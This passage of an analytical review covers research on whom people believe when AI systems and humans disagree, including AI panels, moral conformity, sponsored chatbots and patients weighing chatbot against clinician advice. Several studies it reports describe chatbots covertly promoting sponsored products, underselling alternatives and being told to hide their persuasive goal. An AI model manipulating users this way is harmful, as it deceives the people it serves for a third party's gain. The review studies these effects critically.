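Responding this way can be sensible, because an economist whom four journalists all chose to quote may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students, who lacked the expertise to check their sources, and got much the same result. In another experiment, they first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and the rest chose a shared source. When they read the articles, even those who had chosen separate sources did not rate the two kinds of agreement significantly differently. Their ratings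 differed by six points, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference of that size.

People were much better at telling independent reports from repeated ones when the question was whether a bear had been on a school campus. Four reports from different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but four reports that all relied on one witness raised it by only 4. People easily see that repeating one witness's account doesn't add another witness, but it is harder to see what repetition adds when the claim is a forecast or an expert judgement.

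Yousif and colleagues' results suggest that people may have trouble discounting agreement among chatbots, though the researchers did not test any. Readers in these experiments could see the name of the shared expert, but three assistants that learned about wool from the same web pages may each give the advice in different words and name no source.

### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most detailed experiment on how people use several AIs at once. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They made each prediction twice, before and after advice from one, three or five AIs. Their first answers were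 right 64% of the time on average.

Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put the reasons for each model's answers into words. The models had learned from different random samples of the same 500 examples, so they often disagreed but were not fully independent.

On the income task, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. People with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than people with one on either task, and the number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. If the AIs' errors had been independent, following the majority would have given 78% accuracy with three AIs and 84% with five. Participants fell well short of that, partly because they sometimes overruled the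 majority and probably also because the AIs made some of the same errors.

Agreement within the panel made people rely on it more, but adding AIs did not do so consistently. The next table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer in a panel of three.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous | Switched when the majority was right: split 2–1 | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: split 2–1 |
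|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People were more likely to accept the AIs' answer when all of them agreed, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, they gave up about four in five of their right answers when all three AIs were wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found, on a smaller scale, that teams were misled more often when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

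With five AIs, a single dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. Tsuchiya and Baba see this as relief from pressure to conform. But there is little sign that the dissenter helped people notice when the majority was wrong, since people did not keep their correct answers significantly more often on any task. On the reoffending task, they became less likely to accept the majority's correct answers, and their accuracy on cases where they had initially disagreed with the panel fell from 67% to 37%.

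When the panel split three to two, people lost confidence on the income and reoffending tasks, and the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A simpler explanation is that a split panel provides little evidence. If five equally accurate AIs err independently, two votes on each side cancel out and leave the evidence of one AI, which is right 70% of the time. A four-to-one majority would be right 93% of the time and a unanimous panel 99%, though these percentages would be lower if the AIs shared errors. People were therefore responding in the right direction when they followed a unanimous panel much more readily than a divided one.

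The experiment produced only limited evidence of social pressure. Average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the six groups with several AIs, the group that judged reoffending with five AIs. Giving three AIs human names, faces and a conversational style made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Some participants did say they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others said they had treated the panel as a vote. Participants had good reason to look to the AIs for information, since most people in Japan know little about American incomes in the 1990s.

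A second experiment suggests that people also consider whether the AIs seem independent. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant and changed least when one opposed the participant and two agreed. Some participants dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their own view.

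Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results do not show how much weight people would give to a friend who contradicted the whole panel.

### Six people and one AI

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of a human majority and an AI on moral judgments. In Moscow, 165 people judged 18 dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. A control group answered alone. Each person in another group joined a video call with six actors posing as participants and answered after four of them. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the same answer, which went against common moral opinion. Two further groups heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI, but a hidden experimenter was playing recordings of a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical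 justification.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and that the AI without reasons influenced them less. On their index, where lower scores are supposed to mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The difference between the first two was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't show that their influence was equal.

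The index is hard to interpret. The paper first defines conformity as the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the actors or the AI, but the reported scores measure how far participants' answers were from "predicted" answers derived from the control group. Venerina and colleagues had chosen the actors' and AI's answers to contradict the control group's, so anyone who followed them should have received a higher score, not a lower one. The published conclusion holds if the "predicted" answers were those of the actors and the AI. If they were the control group's answers, the scores would mean the AI that gave bare answers had the most influence. The interviews favour the published conclusion, since people who heard only bare answers called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed it needed more training.

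What people said aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form in 56% of cases in the group with human actors, but in only 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that did not. Apparently, many people agreed aloud with the human majority to avoid standing out, while hardly anyone pretended to agree with the AI. This is the best evidence here that normative influence is much weaker with machines. It also means that someone who repeats an AI's answer is more likely to believe it than someone who repeats a human group's answer.

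The experiment does not show that one AI is generally as persuasive as six people. The AI gave reasons and the actors did not, so the actors might have had more influence if they had given reasons too. It is also uncertain how much reasons matter, because Landes and colleagues found that an AI's moral advice was no more persuasive when it included sensible reasons.

### Groups of people and agents

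The experiments described so far used AIs as advisers, but *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made them members of the group. In each session, 24 players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Players then saw their partner's description and earned more money the more similar it was to their own. The share of players who were AI agents ranged from zero to three quarters. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were.

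Afterwards, people reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Allowing for how similar the descriptions were, people rated their willingness 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. They were more willing to adopt descriptions close to what the whole group was saying.

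People were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AIs when AI agents made up half of the group or less. When agents made up three quarters, people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt those partners' descriptions. Only six people took part in that session, so the reversal could easily be specific to them.

The penalty may also be a reaction to the style of the descriptions rather than to AI as such. People guessed who was an AI from the descriptions, and the AI agents tended to list triangles and squares where humans saw a sitting rabbit. Someone who disliked a dry, geometric description might have rejected it and also guessed that it came from an AI.

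People gave way most where agents were most numerous, but they agreed less with the group's final description when three quarters of the players were agents than when an eighth were. They may have given way without being persuaded or afraid to disagree, because the game paid players for matching their partners, and a person surrounded by agents earned more by talking about triangles. The woman has no such reason to go along with several assistants, since the number who say the rug is safe doesn't affect whether it shrinks.

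## Do people think an AI means well?

Confidence and agreement help a listener judge whether an informant knows the answer. She also has to judge whether it will answer honestly, and she bases that on how benevolent it seems. When the informant is a person, good will can matter more than expertise. The woman with the rug might believe a friend who knows little about wool over a carpet dealer who knows a lot, because the dealer would profit from selling her another rug.

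A woman who asks an AI assistant how to get wine out of a rug might distrust it because it can't care whether the rug survives. Or she might trust it because it gains nothing from a ruined rug and has no opinion of the person who spilled the wine. But having no motive to deceive is different from meaning well. A stranger on a bus has no reason to lie to her about the rug, and unlike a friend, he also has no reason to warn her that the dye might run.

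Even if an AI model has no motives, the company that runs it does. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight when their instructions gently favoured it, although it cost about twice as much. Researchers wrote those instructions, so the test shows that a company could steer its assistant this way, but is not evidence that any company does.

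People expect slightly less kindness from an AI than from a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* measured this in economic games, in which one player's choices affect another's earnings. Participants' belief in the other player's kindness averaged 0.61 with an AI and 0.66 with a human. But someone who expects less kindness from an AI can still think it less likely than a person to cheat.

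### Enforcing rules and making them

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish a moral decision-maker, which works out what is right, from a *moral compliance* agent, which applies rules that others have already set, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain.

In four experiments, people read about a company that had given the compliance role to either an AI or a human, then rated the company, mainly on how willing they were to buy from it. They rated the company higher with the AI in all four. For sports shoes, willingness to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the human. For a bank, the ratings were 5.24 and 4.21, and participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

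In these scenarios, the human was one of the company's executives, and participants read that executives earned more when profits were higher. The results may therefore show that participants preferred an AI to a person with a conflict of interest, not to people in general.

The fourth experiment, with 601 people, tested whether motives explained the AI's advantage. Nyilasy and colleagues told half of the participants that the agent, whether human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If people favoured the AI because they assumed it had no such motives, this information should have shrunk its lead. Willingness to buy fell by more than a point for both agents, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants attributed stronger ulterior motives to the human even when the bad report was the same for both. Part of the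 AI's lead may instead have come from an expectation that machines apply rules more consistently.

In the last experiment, 302 people compared an AI with a man called Everett, whom the scenario did not describe as an executive. They used a slider to rate which would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (Everett) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47 for enforcing existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be. People were more willing to accept an AI as an enforcer, but even in that role they did not prefer it to Everett.

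Their reasons also differed between the roles. Among those considering an enforcer, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives and 33% mentioned the idea that moral questions need a human. Among those considering a decision-maker, the figures were 18% and 52%. If the same pattern holds for advice, a tenant might trust an AI to report what her lease says about pets but ask a friend whether the landlord is being fair. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments received any advice.

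Nyilasy and colleagues add that people may come to suspect that someone inside a company is using its AI for their own ends. Assuming that an AI has no motives of its own would then do little to keep people from distrusting it.

### A lenient AI and a harsh human

Motives might also affect which of two conflicting moral judgements people accept. To test this, researchers need a question on which participants have no firm view, or people may side with whoever agrees with them. One such question is whether *justified defection*, refusing to help someone who is known for not helping others, is good or bad. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) found that people tended to call it neither.

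Yamamoto and Suzuki used this question in two experiments, reported in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* (2025). Participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague. In the first experiment, one manager, either human or AI, then judged the refusal good or bad. Participants were slightly less willing to accept a negative judgment than a positive one, but whether the manager was human or AI made no significant difference.

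In the second experiment, participants saw two opposing verdicts side by side, from a human and an AI, two humans, or two AIs. They favoured the AI only when it called the refusal good and the human called it bad. When the human and the AI swapped verdicts, participants did not favour the human.

Yamamoto and Suzuki offer a tentative explanation based on motives. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse revenge, whereas an AI that does so may seem to be applying a rule impersonally. They stress that they did not measure what participants thought about either evaluator's intentions.

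The result could also arise without any beliefs about motives. People may lean slightly towards lenient verdicts and slightly towards AI, with each preference too weak to detect alone. These preferences would add up when the AI is lenient and cancel out when the human is lenient, which is the pattern Yamamoto and Suzuki found. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that people generally trust an AI's moral judgement over a person's.

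### No opinion of the person asking

An honest and kind adviser can still think less of someone after hearing what they did. In the experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, people with something embarrassing to confess were drawn to an AI adviser even though, as Vereckey reports, they rated human advisers as more competent on financial, technological, medical and career problems.

In the experiment with 744 people, the researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers seemed. Either factor could lead people to choose the AI. Being caught exaggerating one's professional qualifications, for example, was embarrassing enough. The gap between the advisers' competence and the judgement people expected from them was a better predictor of whether people would disclose the problem than either factor alone.

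Eric So warns that the AI's appeal here disappears if clients think a person at the company will eventually read what they wrote. The experiments measured whom people would tell, not whose answer they would believe. A woman may tell a chatbot about a debt because it cannot be shocked, and then follow her sister's advice about paying it off.

### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

If good will can outweigh expertise in machines, as it sometimes does in people, a kind robot should be more persuasive than a clever one. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested this in three experiments with 287 American children aged six to nine. They showed the children pictures of the robot Nao that differed only in colour, and described each robot differently. One could remember things and make choices (a mind), one could feel love and know what is nice or mean (a heart), and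 one could feel hunger and pain (a body). A fourth had none of these abilities.

The table shows average ratings from 96 of the children, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Robot has | How nice it is | How smart it is | Wish to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| A heart | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| A body | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| None of these | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The children thought the robot with a heart was the nicest, but they most wanted to learn from the one with a mind. The word "nice" in the description may have influenced which robot they thought was nicest, although it made no difference whether they were asked about niceness soon after the description or later.

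Another 96 children chose between the robots with a mind, a heart or a body. Half heard two robots give conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. From about age seven and a half, these children believed the robot with a mind over the one with a heart more than 63% of the time. The other half learned that two robots had given different numbers of stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot to copy. They showed no preference between the robot with a mind and the one with a heart at any age. On both kinds of question, children were no more likely to choose the robot with a heart than the one with only a body.

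Being nice therefore gave these robots little extra influence, whereas a human informant's niceness affects what children believe. The questions may explain this difference. Good will matters most when an informant might mislead, and the children had no reason to suspect any of these robots. On the sharing question, they also didn't know how much each robot had given, so they couldn't tell whether the nice robot had been generous. The experiment didn't include a human informant for comparison.

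### Learning who is behind the AI

Disclosing a sponsor should change which informant a listener believes, if she knows which answer the sponsor prefers. Suppose that half of all rugs like the woman's can go in the washing machine. As in the earlier example with independent errors, her assistant is right 80% of the time and her friend 70%, so the assistant is right in 63% of their disagreements. Now suppose that a detergent company pays the assistant's developer, and the assistant changes half of its "unsafe" answers to "safe". It then calls 90% of washable rugs safe, but also 60% of unwashable ones. The chance that it is right when it says "safe" and the friend disagrees becomes:

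(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 39%

She should now believe her friend. But if the assistant says the wash is unsafe, she can trust it as much as before, because that answer goes against the sponsor's interest.

Knowing where an AI comes from may lower people's trust in its intentions without making it less persuasive. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. The model was the same in both cases and always argued against the participant's view. Before the debate, participants had less "human-like" trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, in the supposedly Chinese model. They trusted its abilities just as much, and it changed their minds about equally.

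People can also feel that a chatbot cares about them even after being warned about its sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such warnings slightly lowered trust, but people who saw them felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who did not.

Sponsorship gives people a more specific reason to doubt an AI's intentions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the books in their study as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. When people were warned in advance and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly lower. However, the labelled and unlabelled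 groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, and the results are compatible with a real drop of about ten points.

The labels may have failed because the chatbots both praised the sponsored books and undersold the others, by attaching caveats to them or describing them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, and a "Sponsored" label on one book does not reveal that the chatbot has undersold the rest. People also had little reason to resist, because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random and they were no worse on average than the others.

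People did react slightly when Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do. At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after they were told. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot persuaded people much less when they were told exactly what it was trying to do. The experiment had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's position on a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying it as an AI, the shift was 13.1 points, which is unsurprising because at least 98% of people in every group knew it was an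 AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

This third group argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Because they learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim at the same time, the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The fund chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment kept its influence despite a disclosed interest, but those investors did not know which choice the bank's representative wanted. The British participants and the readers who saw "Sponsored" labels knew which choice was being promoted, though the readers had less at stake and never saw the chatbot's instructions.

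Suspicion can also make people reject a correct answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added the political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

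The stronger message reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%. Of the people who read it, 22% completely reversed their mistaken view, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. People who read the stronger message wrote more than the other participants and used the extra words to argue, rather than dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest.

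## Patients between a chatbot and a clinician

A patient whose chatbot and doctor disagree has to use most of the cues described so far at once, often while worried or in pain. The doctor can examine her and could lose their licence over bad advice, but the chatbot has more time for her questions and may sound more certain. She can seldom check either answer herself, and believing the wrong one can seriously harm her health.

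### Why patients resisted medical AI

Early research suggested that most patients would side with the doctor. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that people were wary of medical AI partly because of *uniqueness neglect*, the belief that an algorithm is worse than a person at considering a patient's particular circumstances. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, the same researchers found that people accepted a doctor who used AI about as readily as one who did not. Other experiments have found less favorable views of doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI, even when it was used only for administration.

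Uniqueness neglect is a doubt about competence, so patients who have it may still hold humans and machines to the same standard. A harder test is whether patients would accept worse information to deal with a person. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports that surgical patients preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI with more accurate information. However, the paper's text and figure caption attach the labels "A" and "B" to opposite options, so there is some doubt about which option the patients chose.

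Most patients don't think they face that trade-off, because they expect the doctor to be better informed. In *Comparing Patient's Confidence in Clinical Capabilities in Urology*, patients had more confidence in physicians than in AI to diagnose (4.13 versus 3.10) and recommend treatment (4.21 versus 3.15). The exception was the time each would give them.

### The same advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT

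To isolate the effect of the source, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, labeled health advice as coming from a licensed nurse answering through an online portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each of the 1,502 US adults in the study read conversations about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs.

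The table gives the average ratings. The first two rows combine the cholesterol and chest discomfort scenarios.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

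Participants rated the human nurse best on every measure, but they rated all three sources above the midpoint for competence and benevolence. The benevolence questions covered, for instance, whether the source was unbiased and likely to tell the whole story, so they measured something closer to honesty than to kindness. Describing the AI as a specialist gave it no significant advantage over ChatGPT. Participants did not think either AI was less politically biased than the nurse on egg freezing, although Landrum and colleagues had expected that they would.

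In the cholesterol and chest discomfort scenarios, half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations and half read advice that was accurate but surprising. Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12, whoever gave it. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source, although the two affected credibility about equally. When participants rated whether the patient should take the advice, the gap between expected and surprising advice (0.28 points) was nearly twice the gap between the nurse and either AI.

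Surprising advice lost more credibility in the high-risk scenario (0.48 points) than in the low-risk one (0.20). Landrum and colleagues attribute this to people relying more on intuition when they feel threatened. Participants may instead have preferred the more cautious answer, since the expected advice about chest discomfort was to go to the emergency room and the surprising advice was to treat it as acid reflux.

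In an exploratory analysis, people who were more sceptical of medicine and more confident in managing their own health thought the AI nurse, though not ChatGPT, was more competent. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that sceptics saw the AI and human nurses as equally competent, and that her team was testing whether the result would hold up. The published figures suggest that few people are sceptical enough to see them that way. At an average level of scepticism, people rated the human nurse 0.56 standard deviations more competent than the AI nurse, and this gap shrank by 0.22 for each standard deviation of extra scepticism. It would close only at about 2.5 standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in a hundred would reach if scepticism follows a normal distribution.

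These participants read about someone else's symptoms and received advice from only one source. Landrum and colleagues also excluded anyone who could not say which source the advice came from, so the source label probably mattered more in the experiment than it would to a patient who barely notices it.

### A radiologist and an AI read the same scan

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a lung cancer scan that an AI and a doctor both read. When the two disagreed, one found a 7-millimetre nodule, estimated the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommended another scan in six months. The other measured 9 millimetres, estimated the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended further imaging immediately. Participants then chose between waiting and immediate imaging.

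| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Chose immediate imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 37% |
| Wait | Wait | 37% |
| Wait | Immediate imaging | 52% |
| Immediate imaging | Wait | 64% |

The radiologist had more influence than the AI. When the two disagreed, immediate imaging was 12 percentage points more popular if the radiologist was the one recommending it. But the AI's warning led about 15 in 100 people to reject a radiologist's advice that they would otherwise have followed. In every group where the radiologist recommended immediate imaging, the AI disagreed, so the experiment can't show how many people an AI's reassurance would persuade to wait.

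Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI finds something more serious. Participants may also have chosen immediate imaging out of caution. Someone who gave the AI and the radiologist equal weight could average the midpoints of their two risk ranges, 1.5% and 10%, and estimate her risk at about 6%. The scenario recommended immediate imaging at that level of risk, so she could choose it without thinking the AI more reliable than the radiologist.

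People's general attitudes to treatment also mattered. Those who usually want as much medical care as possible agreed more with a radiologist who recommended immediate imaging and less with one who recommended waiting, as expected if people side with whoever shares their view. Those who usually avoid treatment disagreed more with the radiologist who recommended immediate imaging, but agreed no more than average with the one who recommended waiting.

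Participants also rated radiologists lower, at 6.8 out of 10 rather than about 7.5, when the radiologist recommended waiting and the AI did not. Madanay and colleagues worry that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect their reputations. The participants were members of the public rather than patients due for lung screening, and nobody told them how accurate the radiologist or the AI was.

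### An AI second opinion during a consultation

Agreement from the AI did not improve the radiologist's ratings, but it had mixed effects in an experiment about therapy. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered to consult an AI assistant, CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

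Participants saw more medical uncertainty when CareBot disagreed with the doctor, and those who saw more uncertainty trusted the doctor less. When CareBot agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. The university's press release, Tutella (2026), *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links perceived laziness to disagreement. The journal abstract is probably the better guide, since the researchers' earlier conference abstract, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust* (2025), also links perceived laziness to agreement. But in the press release S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, discusses what doctors can do to seem less lazy after a disagreement, so the matter isn't quite settled.

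According to Tutella, these effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement also created more uncertainty among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. People who apply one standard to both sources would respond this way. The experiment is weaker evidence about real consultations, since the doctor was a chatbot and the patients had no history with it.

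### Inaccurate answers that read well

Patients can weigh a chatbot's answer properly only if they have some idea when it is wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. GPT-3, an early language model, answered 150 of the questions, and four physicians judged the accuracy of its answers. The study later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*.

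In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing that some came from an AI.

| Source of the answer | Readers who thought it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
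|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers considered the AI's accurate answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. Their ratings of the AI's inaccurate answers and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly, nor did their willingness to follow the advice in any of the types of answer.

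The "low accuracy" group included answers that three physicians said might be accurate and a fourth said were accurate, so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than false. The doctors' answers were also not a high standard for comparison. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors usually answer on such forums as volunteers. Some of their replies contained spelling mistakes and garbled sentences, and readers found them harder to understand. Other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, also found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

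The result shows that people without medical training cannot reliably spot a bad answer by reading it. They might do better if they also saw a doctor's conflicting answer, but nobody in these experiments saw two answers to the same question. The result is not evidence about current models, which make different and probably less obvious mistakes than GPT-3 did.

In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled the answers at random. Readers trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones, which could do the most harm.

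Liao and Sundar found that a chatty style can make false health advice more believable, and a fluent explanation can do the same. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when it was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople gain on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 is about equal to 0.38 × 21. That average counts all mistakes equally, although some, such as a missed melanoma, are more serious than others.

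Experienced primary care physicians resisted the wrong explanations better than medical students did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. But even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

### What patients do outside experiments

Gallup and West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults and found that 25% had used AI for health information or advice. Only 4% of these users strongly trusted its accuracy, yet the survey implies that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit to a health care provider after using it. A March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, found that about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed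 up with a professional. KFF also found that younger adults were less likely to follow up.

These people may have had minor problems that needed no doctor, and some could not easily have seen one. PBS reports that a small but significant share of people in the Gallup study used AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. Whatever their reasons, no clinician had the chance to correct the AI's answer.

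Polls give different impressions of how open Americans are to AI in medical care. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports that 42% of adults in an Ohio State University poll were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes a November 2026 survey in which most Americans were comfortable with AI in their care as long as humans kept oversight. Neither result measures whom people believe when an AI and a clinician disagree.

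The closest evidence is *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026), a study based on interviews with 48 people in China who had asked a chatbot about their health. When the chatbot and the doctor differed slightly, people mostly asked the doctor to explain or went to another doctor. One patient with recurring gum disease was afraid of the tooth extraction their dentist had recommended. A chatbot had mentioned irrigation, so the patient asked to try that first, and the dentist agreed.

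A larger disagreement, by contrast, made one patient trust a doctor less. A chatbot suggested that the patient's radiating pain could be shingles, but the doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong. The patient's loss of trust may have been unfair, because checking for a more serious illness can be the right decision even when the result is negative.

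Many interviewees hid their chatbot use because they feared the doctor would feel distrusted, but those who mentioned it generally said the doctor had responded well. A survey of 75 Shanghai doctors in Shanghai Observer's *信医生，还是信AI?* (2026) also suggests that the fear is exaggerated. If a patient's AI advice differed from their own judgement, 48% of the doctors said they would discuss it with the patient, 20% would explain the difference in detail, and fewer than 3% would reject the advice outright. However, doctors may be less patient in a crowded clinic than they say they are.

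Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had used AI for health questions. They trusted doctors most as a source of health information (3.82 out of 5), and trusted chatbots (3.66) about as much as family and friends (3.63). People whose chatbot tended to agree with their doctors trusted doctors more. Some patients may therefore be using the chatbot to judge the doctor, which is reasonable only if the chatbot is accurate and is not just repeating the doctor's view.

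### How often AI and doctors are right

On difficult diagnoses, an AI can now be much more accurate than a general physician. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

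A diagnostic question has many possible answers, so both informants can be wrong when they disagree. The table assumes that their errors are independent and that they never make the same wrong diagnosis. The first two rows start from the accuracy figures in Microsoft's study. The last row uses invented figures for a doctor who has examined the patient and a chatbot that has only her brief description.

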